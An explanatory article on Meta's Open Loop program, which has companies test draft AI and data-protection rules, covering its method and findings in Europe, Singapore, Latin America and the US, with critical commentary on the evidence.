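# Open Loop: Meta's policy prototyping program for AI governance

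## What is Open Loop, and how does it test a rule?

Open Loop is a program in which Meta, the company behind Facebook and Instagram, has other companies try out rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and reports the results to policymakers. Each rule may be a mock law that exists only for the test, a bill that legislators are debating, or voluntary guidance already in use. This method is called policy prototyping. In its basic form, a small group of those who would have to follow a rule tests a draft, called the policy prototype, before any government adopts it. The goal is for the resulting rules to be "understandable, effective and feasible in practice".

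Meta funds and runs the program. The program's first report, *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021), describes it as "initiated and supported by Facebook", as Meta was then called. Norberto Andrade announced the program as Facebook's global policy lead for digital and AI ethics. Two years later, *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (Andrade and Zarra, 2023) listed him as Meta's director of AI policy and his coauthor, Antonella Zarra, as an AI policy program manager at the company. Outside firms do some of the work. The consultancy Considerati helped design and run the first European test, and Accenture was Meta's partner in the United States. Open Loop also calls itself a consortium of regulators, businesses, academics and civil society groups, but its membership changes with each program, apart from Meta.

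### Origins in Singapore

The method began with data protection. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, has worked with Facebook on policy prototyping since October 2018, according to IMDA's *About Policy Prototyping*. They worked through a Facebook scheme for startups in the region, which joined workshops called "Design Jams". There, Meta's staff and interface designers helped the startups improve their products, while policymakers, academics and business representatives tried policy prototypes on real business cases. The first report, in late 2019, dealt with notice, consent and disclosure. This background helps explain why the method treats a law much as a software company treats an unfinished product, giving it to some users, watching where they have trouble, and fixing it before release.

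Open Loop then ran two tests of AI rules in 2020. The Singapore test began in April, according to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping*. The European test ran from September to November and used a mock law on risk assessment. Open Loop's report on it, *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*, came out on 11 January 2021, the day the program launched publicly. In Facebook's *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021), Andrade explained that the program was meant to create an "open loop" of practical lessons between the people who make policy and those who have to carry it out.

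### The programs

Open Loop has run or announced eleven programs. The table follows its own descriptions and counts.

| Place | Dates | Text under test | Partners | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Asia-Pacific | April 2020 to March 2021 | Prototype on AI transparency and explainability, from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework | IMDA; Personal Data Protection Commission | 12 |
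| Europe | September to November 2020 | Mock law requiring an Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA) | Considerati | 10, two of them for the first week only |
| Mexico | February to August 2021 | Framework and playbook on AI transparency and explainability | C Minds; Inter-American Development Bank (IDB); support from the data protection institute INAI | 10 |
| European Union | First phase June to July 2022; reports until June 2023 | Selected articles of the 2021 draft AI Act | Estonian government; Malta Digital Innovation Authority; Considerati; Hyve Innovate | More than 50 |
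| Brazil | September 2022 to April 2023 | Playbook on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) | Instituto Liberdade Digital; two public bodies as observers | 9 organizations |
| Uruguay | September 2022 to April 2023 | Playbook on PETs | C Minds; the e-government agency AGESIC; the data protection regulator URCDP; IDB | 10 organizations |
| India, first program | January to August 2023 | Framework for consulting the people an AI system affects | ArtEZ University of the Arts; The Dialogue | 12 |
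| United States | From November 2023; reports in 2024 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile (voluntary federal guidance) | Accenture | 40 in the first phase |
| United Kingdom | From September 2024; report February 2025 | AI principles of the Competition and Markets Authority | None named | Not given |
| India, second program | From July 2025, for six months | Possible guidance on anonymizing data under India's data protection act and draft rules | None named | More than 50 |
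| Japan | Announced for 2026 | AI Promotion Act, data protection law and AI guidelines for business | None named | Not given |

Open Loop's home page lists September 2020 as the start of its AI Act program, seven months before the European Commission proposed the Act. The announcement of the first AI Act report gives more plausible dates for the first phase, June and July 2022, and lists 62 participants.

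"Connecting policymakers and companies" has meant anything from drafting a text together to sending an agency a report. In Singapore, the regulators developed the prototype jointly with Meta. Estonia and Malta were partners in the test described in Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, although neither could change the draft on its own. Mexico's INAI supported the program there, according to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability*, and Uruguay's regulator collaborated on the playbook in Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, only observed the parallel program, which is described on a separate page also titled Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. For the first Indian program, Open Loop's *Responsible AI Principles through Stakeholder Engagement* lists a Dutch arts university and The Dialogue as partners, but no public body. For the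 American test, Open Loop's *Generative AI Risk Management* promised to share the companies' feedback with NIST, the standards institute that wrote the guidance.

### Is the program still active?

Meta had not closed Open Loop by mid-2026, but the program has produced little recently. The last prototype test with a published report appears to be the British one. From June to September 2025, Open Loop held workshops called Sprints in six European cities, where more than 120 business leaders, lawyers, developers and governance experts discussed how to simplify EU digital law. Its report on the workshops came out after the Commission released its simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025. The table omits the Sprints because they had no prototype for participants to apply.

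Open Loop promised a report on the second Indian program for early 2026, but none seems to have appeared. In June 2026 it still described the Japanese program, which will focus on biometric data and wearable devices, as upcoming. Yet it promised the final Japanese report for "early 2026", which had already passed, so the timetable deserves little trust.

### The steps of a test

Open Loop's *How we work* sets out five steps for testing a rule. The organizers begin by asking what stage the rule has reached, what the regulator wants to achieve, and which requirements look unclear, technically unfeasible or costly. They use the answers to draw up a "theory of change", which explains how the rule's requirements should lead to the intended benefits. The questions are slanted towards finding requirements that may be too heavy, and none is about whether a requirement is too weak. The choice of rule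 matters too. The first European test was of an impact assessment that Facebook itself had suggested in its response to a European Commission white paper.

Next the organizers recruit a consortium. Ideally, it includes policymakers who give strategic guidance and vet the outcomes, academics who supply expertise, civil society organizations that speak for consumers and citizens, and companies that do the testing. The partners then write the prototype, along with a playbook and a test framework. The playbook gives companies practical guidance on how to comply, with steps and examples. The test framework sets out how the organizers will judge whether the prototype meets its goals.

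In the fourth step the companies apply the prototype to their own products, and the organizers assess it on five criteria:

- clarity: whether participants understand what the text asks of them;
- effectiveness: whether the text achieves the goals its drafters set;
- cost: what it takes to comply with the rule and to enforce it;
- effects on others: what the rule does to the various groups it touches;
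- unintended consequences: anything it causes that nobody wanted.

The last step is a report with recommendations to policymakers. At the launch in 2021, Facebook also promised that participants would improve the prototype before the recommendations went out, but the later description doesn't list this as a separate step.

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, interviews and workshops. The first European test added "mobile ethnography". Ethnography is the study of people in their own surroundings, usually by a researcher who spends time among them. In the mobile version, participants do the recording by answering questions in a phone app and adding text, audio, video or diagrams as they work. Andrade and Kontschieder believed that nobody had used the technique in law and policy before. They write that it let them observe how companies carried out the assessment in their everyday operations.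 But the organizers saw only what participants chose to put into the app, so the method is closer to a work diary than to direct observation. A diary written during the task is still better evidence than a questionnaire filled in from memory a month later.

The same test shows how the organizers can test a law separately from its guidance. The companies read the mock law in the first week, simulated compliance in the second and reflected on it in the third. They received the playbook only in the fourth week, when they said what they would now do differently. But by then every company had also had three weeks' practice, and there was no second group working without a playbook, so nobody can tell how much the guidance changed their minds.

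### A worked example

In an invented example, a firm called Fernhill uses software to decide on applications for small loans, and the rule is "A company whose AI system refuses a person a service must tell that person the main reason."

The organizers suspect that "main reason" is vague, because software like Fernhill's weighs hundreds of factors at once. They write the sentence up as an article of law and prepare a playbook advising companies to name the factor that would have changed the outcome had it been different. Fernhill and nine other firms sign up.

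Fernhill's compliance officer first gets the article without the playbook. She rates its clarity at three out of five and leaves a voice note in the app asking whether offering a smaller loan counts as refusing. An engineer takes twenty old refusals and drafts the letters that the rule would require, without sending them. This takes him two days, which he uses to roughly estimate a yearly figure. When the playbook arrives, they rewrite half the letters. At the closing workshop, another firm objects that fraudsters would learn from honest reasons what to lie about. The report recommends defining "refuse" and issuing a playbook together with the law.

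The organizers have learned which words confused Fernhill, what its staff think they could do and what they expect it to cost. Legislators can use this information, and it is easy to gather early. But no applicant has read a letter, so the test can't show whether the reasons would help anyone contest a mistaken refusal. No inspector has checked the letters against the software either. And unlike a company under a real law, Fernhill faced no fine and had no reason to cut corners.

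### What the method leaves out

Andrade and Kontschieder admit several of these limits in their own test. Ten companies are too few to give representative figures. A full risk assessment can take from three months to more than a year, but the whole project lasted six weeks, so the companies simulated one at a high level and estimated some of their answers about time. Nobody enforced the requirements, and Andrade and Kontschieder suggest that regulators join later tests to try out enforcement. All the participants were startups or young, growing firms. This limit applies more to the first test than to the method, since the American program also included established multinationals.

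The lack of evidence about effects on the public is more fundamental, because it was part of the design. Andrade and Kontschieder considered risk assessment a suitable topic because the prototype placed requirements only on the participants, so no patient, citizen or consumer could be harmed by it. This is a sound ethical reason, but it also means that the test could not measure any benefit to those people. The mock law's stated goal was to make companies aware of risks and have them find ways to reduce them, and "effectiveness" meant progress towards that goal. A company could pass by writing down a risk and a remedy, whether or not the remedy would have worked. A test of this kind yields forecasts by participants and experts on two of the five criteria, effects on others and unintended consequences.

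The companies were also volunteers, and each chose which product to assess. They did not have to disclose proprietary or sensitive information. Few startups would have joined a test run by Facebook without that assurance, but it left the organizers with little way to check what the companies told them.

### How a regulatory sandbox differs

Policy prototyping differs from a regulatory sandbox, though people easily confuse them because both involve companies, regulators and an experiment. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the sandbox as a supervised space for trying out a new product in real-world conditions before it reaches the market. A sandbox tests the product and largely takes the law as given, while an Open Loop test uses a real product to test a rule. IMDA offers companies both sandboxes and policy prototyping.

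Meta has itself taken part in a sandbox run by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), with a planned system for measuring how well online advertisements work while protecting users' privacy. The ICO was in charge, examined Meta's system, and wrote the final report. In Open Loop, by contrast, Meta organizes the test, its staff or contractors collect the companies' answers, and Meta publishes the conclusions.

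Unlike a regulator's sandbox, Open Loop cannot offer companies legal relief, because Meta has no power to suspend a law. A company that simulates compliance with a mock rule does not need relief anyway. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, a company that keeps to the agreed sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but remains liable for damage to third parties.

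That article also required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The deadline may no longer apply, because the EU has since amended the Act. The Council gave final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the amended law as partly applicable, with full effect in 2028. On 9 September 2026 the Commission also proposed a non-binding Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. Divissenko reads it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, an aim close to what Open Loop says it wants from policy prototyping.

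## What did the European tests find?

In Open Loop's first European test, a few startups applied a mock law to their own products. In the second, a larger group mostly answered questions about the EU's draft AI Act.

### Facebook's alternative to outside checks

The mock law arose from a dispute over who should check risky AI systems. In a 2020 White Paper, a document for public discussion, the European Commission proposed treating an AI system as high-risk if a company used it in a risky sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and in a way likely to create significant risks. Regulators or outside auditors would have to check such a system before anyone deployed it in the EU.

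Facebook replied that such checks could overburden developers and hold back innovation. According to Andrade and Kontschieder, it wanted companies to assess their own systems instead. It based this proposal on the Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA), a self-assessment that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires before high-risk processing of personal data. Facebook called its version for AI the Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA). A company would have to consult the regulator beforehand only if it found a high risk that it could not reasonably reduce. Regulators could act against companies that skimped on the assessment or ignored its findings.

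Facebook and Considerati then worked with the participating companies to turn the idea into a mock law. The core was Article 4, which placed the duty on the "user", meaning the organization that deploys the system. It had five paragraphs:

1. Before deploying an automated decision-making system, the user assesses its risks to people's rights and freedoms.
2. If a high risk is likely, the user carries out an ADIA.
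3. An ADIA is always necessary where there is potential for unfair bias or discrimination, where people may lose control or agency, and where large-scale use may affect communities or society.
4. The ADIA describes the system, assesses the quality and representativeness of its training data, assesses the risks to people, and sets out measures against those risks.
5. If a high risk remains that the user cannot or will not reduce, the user consults the supervisory authority before deployment.

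Article 4 left open what the authority could do after that consultation.

### Ten startups and a bank-fraud model

The ten startups made products ranging from a face-swapping app to software for monitoring patients. Two of them, Reface and the translation company Unbabel, took part only in the first week. The other eight carried out an assessment and later compared it with the playbook, which contained a ten-step method, a list of values that AI can affect, a classification of harms and examples of countermeasures.

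Feedzai, which sells software for preventing financial crime, chose a model that estimates whether an application for a new bank account is fraudulent. A bank uses the estimate to help decide whether to open the account. The main danger is that the model flags honest applicants. Its overall accuracy could look good even if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest applicants in one district and 4 percent in another. Feedzai recognized that such errors could be more common among people of certain ages, jobs or places of residence, and that people without bank accounts have a harder time getting credit and building wealth.

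Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in fairness, so Feedzai compares them on both before choosing one. It audits the chosen model for bias every month and has data scientists and fraud analysts examine samples of the model's predictions.

This is a good example of what an ADIA can produce in a company that already knows how to measure fairness. But Feedzai called itself the developer and the bank the user, and Article 4 of the mock law made the user responsible for the assessment. The bank would therefore have had to assess a model it had not built, and the test did not cover this. Feedzai also warned that the law gave users too much discretion, because it offered no guidance on how to judge whether a countermeasure worked.

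### What the startups missed

The participants generally found the law clear on paper, but only half were confident they could comply from the legal text alone. They had trouble with some of its terms. One participant pointed out that chart-drawing software could count as an automated decision-making system, since it processes data and helps people decide. Allegro.ai, which provides tools for building AI, did not fit neatly into any of the law's roles and assessed an imaginary customer's product. Unbabel measured "large scale" by the number of words its models processed, while Irida Labs, which analyzes video, considered how many people its cameras might record and for how long.

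All the companies found risks in their products. Most were technical faults, such as biased data or poor performance. Far fewer companies considered what a product might do to people or society even when it worked as intended.

The playbook helped companies identify risks in their products. Evo, which sells pricing software, began to ask whether its product affected shoppers' freedom of choice. RiAtlas, whose software classifies patients' health, realized that insurers could use the results to personalize policies. Rogervoice, which transcribes phone calls for deaf people, saw that a shortage of recordings from some age groups and accents could lead to discrimination.

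Andrade and Kontschieder report that every company said it would change its assessment after reading the playbook, although elsewhere they write "the overwhelming majority". The group was also small, with only eight companies left. Andrade and Kontschieder give the share of companies that had taken each of the playbook's ten steps before seeing it, but not how many companies answered. The shares are all multiples of 20 percent, which suggests that only five of the eight did. If so, three had estimated how likely harm was, and only two had considered the consequences of their countermeasures.

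The mock law was meant to get companies to identify risks, judge how serious they were, find countermeasures and check whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Most companies managed to identify risks and find countermeasures, but not to judge how serious the risks were or whether the remaining risk was acceptable, partly because Article 4 did not explicitly ask for these two steps. Andrade and Kontschieder call the law on its own "only partly successful" in one chapter and successful overall in the next. Open Loop's web summary omits the qualification and refers to the "effectiveness" of ADIA assessments.

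The companies most often estimated that an assessment would take 5 to 50 hours. All of them would involve legal and technical staff, and some would also need outside lawyers. Andrade and Kontschieder found no evidence that this would be too heavy a burden, especially for companies that already carried out DPIAs. But the estimates came from a shortened exercise, and the range is wide.

### Procedure or prescription?

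Andrade and Kontschieder's first recommendation is to "focus on procedure instead of prescription". They favor a series of steps by which each company works out the risks of its own system, over a fixed list that automatically makes a system high-risk because of its sector or intended use. They write that the procedural approach "will do a better job" of helping organizations assess risks in context. Facebook had asked for the same approach before the test began.

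The test cannot support that comparison, because no company worked under a prescriptive rule. A fair trial would have given some companies the White Paper's criteria and others the mock law, then had independent experts judge which group caught more of the serious risks. Andrade and Kontschieder also argue that a fixed list will struggle to keep up because AI systems continue to change after release. That may be true, but the test did not show it, since it lasted four weeks and covered only one procedure.

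Some of the findings suggest the opposite. Companies that relied on their own judgment overlooked social risks until they received lists of values and harms. Most did not rate how serious their risks were, yet the scheme depends on that step, because a company that never rates a risk as high has no reason to consult the regulator. Andrade and Kontschieder want lawmakers to specify clearly and narrowly which risks a law covers.

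A list that prompts a company to think is still different from one that settles the answer. Feedzai's assessment supports procedure, because it found a plausible risk of discrimination in banking, which was not among the Commission's examples of risky sectors. A legislator could also combine the two approaches by listing the uses that always need an assessment and leaving companies to judge the rest, roughly as the third paragraph of Article 4 did. The test best supports a more modest conclusion, that a law on risk assessment should come with detailed guidance from the start.

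### Testing the draft AI Act

The draft AI Act set strict requirements for high-risk systems. Open Loop and its Estonian and Maltese partners tested selected articles of the act for three weeks in mid-2022. Sixty-two participants from 53 companies left 2,966 posts on a closed online forum, including multiple-choice answers.

Forty-two of the companies had fewer than 50 employees, and four had more than 250. Four of the companies had taken part in the ADIA test. The group also included two law firms, a university and five sellers of "AI governance solutions".

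In most of the exercises, participants rated how clear a requirement was or how confident they were of meeting it, and discussed hypothetical cases. They did not have to produce the documents the draft required. A confident answer therefore shows that a participant expected to meet the requirement, which is weaker evidence than a completed assessment like Feedzai's.

Open Loop concluded that most participants found the provisions clear and feasible. Their objections were more informative.

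#### Who is responsible?

Article 3 defined the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or into service under its own name. The user was whoever used a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Most participants could say which role they had, but when Open Loop asked whether the two roles are always clearly distinct, 45 percent of the 48 who answered disagreed. Many providers build other companies' models into their products, which makes them users too. Customers may also help develop the products they buy by supplying training data or setting requirements.

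In one invented case, an online retailer hires consultants to build a model for choosing job candidates. The consultants train it with an open-source framework from a "social technology company" and data from a marketing firm, and the model turns out to be biased against women. Participants most often held the retailer liable, followed by the consultants. Some blamed the marketing firm, but few blamed the maker of the framework. Meta has an interest in that last finding because it is a social technology company with its own open-source framework, PyTorch.

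#### Risks and data

Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems to manage "known and foreseeable risks", including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Most of the 45 people who answered said they would assess risks even if their system were not high-risk, though their answers did not bind them. Most also thought they understood the phrase, but a substantial number did not. Credo AI, which sells governance services, asked whether a risk had to be foreseeable to a regulator, a data scientist or a sociologist.

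As in the ADIA test, participants thought more about causes, such as biased data, than about the people a system might harm. They also found misuse hard to predict. But when Open Loop described a face-matching tool for the police that clients ended up using on dates and at parties, most said its maker could have foreseen this, which is easier to say after hearing about the misuse.

Participants objected most clearly to Article 10, which required the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. They thought it was feasible to make data relevant and representative, but dismissed "free of errors" and "complete" as unrealistic. Wayve, which works in transport, pointed out that even a complete dataset would no longer be fit for purpose if someone used the system in a new context.

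Open Loop also showed participants softer wording from the European Parliament, which would require data to be error-free "to the best extent possible" and as complete as possible. Some participants saw a slight improvement, while others found the new wording just as vague and hard to measure. Open Loop's executive summary reports only that participants saw it as an improvement. Andrade and Zarra, summarizing the results for Meta in 2023, wrote that participants "encourage" the "best effort" approach. Participants rejected the absolute wording, but their support for Parliament's alternative was much weaker than Meta's account suggests.

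#### Documents, explanations and oversight

Article 11 required providers to draw up technical documentation. Participants were fairly confident they could describe their systems, but they expected it to take a great deal of work. Only half of the 40 respondents understood how much detail the draft required about a system's development. A company that builds on another firm's pre-trained model may not know what data the model was trained on. Some limitations also become apparent only once people use a system, but the draft required the documentation before the system went on the market.

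Open Loop tentatively blamed the draft for being too prescriptive, arguing that each detailed requirement raises new questions. But participants asked for templates, measures and guidance, so many wanted more detail if it was useful. Open Loop also suggested that small companies might reduce risk more by spending their compliance budgets elsewhere, but the exercise did not test this.

Articles 13 and 14 dealt with transparency and human oversight. Most of the 37 people who answered were at least somewhat confident that they could make a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. Some warned that simpler models are easier to explain but may perform worse, or that companies could game a system once they knew how it worked.

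Participants distinguished between operating a system and overseeing it. A doctor should be able to use a diagnostic tool with little technical skill, but whoever monitors the tool for errors and bias needs much more. Open Loop sensibly recommended that the Act treat these two groups separately, because the doctor needs an explanation of one result and the supervisor needs to know how the system performs overall.

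### How much weight can the numbers bear?

The 45 percent who disagreed about users and providers amount to about 22 people. For a random sample, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave that answer and n is the number who responded. With p = 0.45 and n = 48, the margin is about 14 percentage points either way. The true share among all such companies could plausibly be from 31 to 59 percent, so even a random sample of this size could not show whether most companies disagreed.

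This sample was not random, because most participants joined after a personal invitation and the rest applied through Open Loop's website or social media. The formula accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, so it cannot correct for whom Open Loop chose to invite or who accepted. The number of answers varied from 53 on data quality to 36 on human oversight.

Meta also offered participants talks and question sessions with its PyTorch and AI research teams, and selected companies that continued to the second phase could receive advertising credits for its platforms. These benefits were modest, and there is no evidence that they changed anyone's answers, but they may have attracted companies already on good terms with Meta.

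Open Loop admits that its participants may have been biased because the Act would probably apply to them, that they may have misjudged their own ability to comply, and that the findings may not represent medium-sized and large companies. Companies facing new duties have a reason to call them impractical, but companies that sell governance services gain customers from detailed rules. Fuelle (2023), in *Policy Prototyping & Regulatory Sandboxes*, an article for Credo AI, called for more specific guidelines on identifying risks and ended by promoting the company's compliance platform. 2021.AI, which also sells governance services, described itself in *Bridging the gap between tech and policy innovation in Europe* (2022) as "uniquely qualified" to help put the Act into practice.

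For these reasons, the percentages are less useful than the explanations behind them. A single convincing example of a useful dataset that nobody could make error-free shows a problem in the wording, however few people Open Loop asked. A legislator would need a different kind of study to learn how common the problem is or what it would cost to fix.

### The four follow-up reports

Open Loop published four more reports on the draft in 2023. Its summaries give the reports' main recommendations but no sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how much evidence supports each recommendation.

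The first of the two April reports proposed an alternative to the draft's division of AI actors into providers, users and other roles. The second recommended that regulatory sandboxes have clear goals, technical expertise and transparency. In the 2022 forum, almost everyone who discussed sandboxes welcomed them, but participants also wanted legal certainty and protection from enforcement.

One of two June reports took a closer look at risk management and transparency. It recommended continuous monitoring, human oversight, cooperation between the parties involved, and a modular approach to writing instructions for interpreting a system's output. The other, which Fuelle calls *Towards informed AI interactions*, examined when and how to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Open Loop recommended notices designed around users' needs and more information about how AI systems reach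 decisions.

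## What did the tests in Asia, the Americas and the UK find?

Outside Europe, Open Loop has mostly tested voluntary guidance. The Singapore test is the best documented. Open Loop's public summaries of the later programs list recommendations but give little detail about how individual companies did.

### Explaining AI in Singapore

The Singapore prototype consisted of excerpts from the Model AI Governance Framework and its companion self-assessment guide. The excerpts advised companies to document how they chose and trained a model, tell people when they were dealing with AI, and decide in advance who should get which explanation. IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) first published the framework in 2019. Its second edition is still among Singapore's voluntary guidelines, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, a legal guide.

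*AI Transparency & Explainability* (Andrade, 2022) defines transparency as an outsider's ability to access a system's algorithm, data or model, and explainability as the degree to which a given person can understand how the system produced an output. A bank could publish all the code for its lending software without helping a rejected applicant understand the decision. Engineers already used explanation techniques to find faults in their own models, but few companies had tried to explain AI to customers or regulators, so the test focused on that.

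The twelve participants included online shops, travel companies, the consultancy Deloitte and a polytechnic with an enrollment chatbot. Meta, which designed the test and published the results, also took part with a tool that lets Facebook users move chosen friends and pages up their feed. Most participants came through the startup scheme that Meta ran with IMDA.

### From scenario to screen

Andrade mentions Nodeflux, an Indonesian maker of face-recognition and video-analysis systems, often enough to show how the test worked, but does not follow any participant from start to finish.

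In the first phase, participants wrote "explainability scenarios" by choosing from four lists:

| Element | What the company decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Who receives the explanation | Regulator or auditor; business partner; consumer; society |
| Context | What prompts it | Investigation; complaint; business relationship; general use |
| Purpose | What it should achieve | Raise awareness; involve users; show correct operation; explain product features; enable feedback; enable recourse or opting out; change future behavior |
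| Content | What it covers | Rationale; data and model; responsibility; safety and performance; fairness; impact |

Andrade does not list Nodeflux's choices. A business customer might want to know that the face-recognition system works correctly and need figures on its accuracy. For a man the system had mistaken for a shoplifter, the context would be a complaint, the purpose would be recourse, and the content would be the reason for the match.

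In the second phase, participants chose a technique. Some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. More complex models need an extra tool. Suppose a model gives an online seller a scam score of 70 when the average is 20. One such tool, SHAP, divides the 50-point difference among the inputs, perhaps 30 for a new account, 25 for suspiciously low prices and minus 5 for a verified phone number. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have altered the result. In the framework's example, a loan applicant is told that the lender would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15 percent lower.

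Face recognition is harder to explain this way, because the inputs are pixels and no single pixel means much. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Andrade does not name the technique Nodeflux chose. After the program, the company kept working on the problem with Aicadium, a Singapore AI firm that had mentored participants.

In the third phase, which was about design, Nodeflux demonstrated a feature that gave customers reasons when the system made a false match, along with a disclaimer about its limitations. False matches are sensible to explain because they can do serious harm. But the explanation went to the customer operating the system, and the person wrongly matched might never see it.

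QSearch, a Taiwanese company that recommends influencers to advertisers, took a more interactive approach. A client enters a campaign's goal, budget and dates, and the system ranks the factors likely to affect the outcome. The client can then change a factor or its weight and see how the forecast changes. Evercomm, which makes energy-management software, let equipment managers accept or reject a recommendation and used their answers to train the model.

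Halosis, which automates customer chats for social media sellers, gave them a simple choice between replying themselves and having a "virtual assistant" reply, a term it deliberately used instead of "AI". This may help a seller decide whether to turn the feature on, but it is hardly an explanation by Andrade's own definition, because the seller learns nothing about how the assistant arrives at a reply.

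### Clear to read, hard to act on

Participants found the prototype clear and liked that it avoided legal language. Andrade judges it effective because it raised awareness and helped participants identify risks. One participant said that "before this program, we never really considered AI ethics". But the framework's goal was for decisions made with AI to be explainable, transparent and fair, and greater awareness among developers is only a first step towards that.

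Participants were more critical when Open Loop asked whether they could put the text into practice. They wanted more detailed instructions, matched to the stages of building an AI system. They also asked for benchmarks to measure their progress and for examples of failure that showed what had gone wrong and how serious the consequences were. Some advice did not apply to everyone. For instance, a company that sells only to other businesses has little use for guidance on talking to consumers.

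In the second phase, Open Loop gave participants a long technical guide with an eight-step playbook and descriptions of about 25 algorithms and explanation techniques. This was much closer to what they had asked for, but Open Loop didn't test the guide or ask for specific feedback on it, so the test identified a gap in the framework but didn't show whether the guide would fill it.

### Four trade-offs

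Participants described four ways they thought transparency and explainability could conflict with other goals. The test did not measure how large these conflicts were.

Some participants wanted to keep parts of their systems opaque for security reasons. For example, the Indonesian online marketplace Bukalapak gives its sellers a scam score. If it revealed that having a new account raises the score, scammers could open accounts early and wait. Other participants doubted that secrecy was necessary, because an explanation for ordinary users contains much less detail than an attacker would need.

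They also worried about accuracy. One participant said that decision trees are easier to explain than "black box" models but do not perform as well. Andrade notes that researchers dispute this trade-off, and that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends building interpretable models from the start for high-stakes decisions.

The third conflict was with trade secrets, since publishing source code could expose a company's intellectual property. Nodeflux, Bukalapak and Deloitte thought explainability should come first where a system could significantly affect people's safety or lives. The concern about trade secrets applies much more to full transparency than to explainability. The prototype did not ask companies to publish source code, and a lender can tell an applicant that their debt was too high without revealing its code.

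Finally, participants feared that detailed explanations would confuse people or make them more suspicious of AI. Bukalapak suggested starting with the simplest possible explanation and letting people ask for more. Of the four trade-offs, this would have been the easiest to test, by showing short and long explanations to users and asking what they had understood.

Open Loop had planned to test the explanations on their intended audiences, but the participants ran out of time and resources. They presented drafts and mockups at a closing workshop instead, and many of the explanations were never finished. Andrade admits that the organizers probably underestimated the technical work and that two scenarios per company were too many. He praises all the participants for staying committed in one chapter but reports in another that their commitment fluctuated. The results show what developers thought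 a good explanation would look like, but not whether it would have worked.

The same gap affects the recommendations. Andrade urges policymakers to help companies estimate the costs and benefits of explainability, because one participant found the cost "unclear and uncertain". But he gives no figures for what the twelve participants spent, even though the European test had collected rough estimates of hours. Two of his five recommendations are for governments to develop policy with companies and to run more such experiments. The main evidence for these two is that most participants, who had volunteered, considered the experiment worthwhile.

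### Mexico returns to the same subject

The Mexican program also dealt with transparency and explainability, but unlike the Singapore test, it was designed to test both a policy text (a governance framework) and a practical guide (a playbook). Ten companies tried them out in 2021 with support from INAI, Mexico's transparency and data protection institute.

The main recommendations in Open Loop's summary resemble the Singapore findings. Companies should give short, understandable explanations of how a system reaches decisions and processes data, and build them into the product through notifications, messages and visual aids. Open Loop adds that the benefits of explaining a system should outweigh the cost. In the summary, it does not estimate either or say whether the playbook made the framework easier to follow.

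Open Loop published the Mexican report in August 2023, two years after the test ended. The companies had tested the rules for explaining AI before ChatGPT came out, when most of the public had not yet used a chatbot of that kind. Mexico abolished INAI, the independent regulator that supported the test, through a constitutional reform in late 2024, and in March 2025 a new law handed its duties to the federal anti-corruption ministry.

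### Anonymous data in Brazil and Uruguay

In Brazil and Uruguay, the prototype was a playbook for choosing privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let people use data while revealing less about the individuals in it. Nine organizations in Brazil and ten in Uruguay used the playbook, which was meant to help them work out what data protection law required of them and which PET would meet those requirements.

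Removing names is often not enough to make data anonymous. If a hospital deletes patients' names but keeps their birth dates and postcodes, a neighbor may still recognize someone. Open Loop recommended that regulators judge this risk case by case, according to whether anyone who might realistically get the data could identify the people in it. By that standard, the file might be safe with a research team under strict controls but unsafe on a public website.

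This is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it depends heavily on how organizations interpret "realistically". Under many data protection laws, including Brazil's, anonymized data no longer counts as personal data, so a company that underestimates the risk may treat people's data as if the law did not protect it. Organizations that want to use the data have a reason to underestimate the risk, and the test had no way to correct for that.

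Open Loop also asked policymakers to make clear that organizations may process personal data to anonymize it. Otherwise, a company might need permission to use the data before it could protect people by anonymizing it. Other recommendations were public funding for open-source PETs that smaller organizations could use without much adaptation, more discussion between companies and other interested groups, and regulatory sandboxes.

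The summaries for Brazil and Uruguay list the same five recommendations in the same words. Open Loop advertises the Uruguayan recommendations as suited to the country's "unique context", but none of the five is specific to Uruguay. The two groups may have had the same problems, and agreement between them would strengthen the findings.

### Generative AI in the United States

The American program was about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In the first phase, from January to April 2024, 40 companies discussed two parts of risk management under NIST's voluntary framework. One was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The other was reducing the risks of synthetic content, such as a fake recording of a politician's voice.

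The companies included startups, multinationals and firms that sell AI risk and assurance services. The program also had an expert group with at least one civil society member, LGBT Tech (Ithier, 2024, *LGBT Tech's Role in the Open Loop US Program*). The first-phase report was out by June 2024. Open Loop's summary gives the report's topics but not its conclusions.

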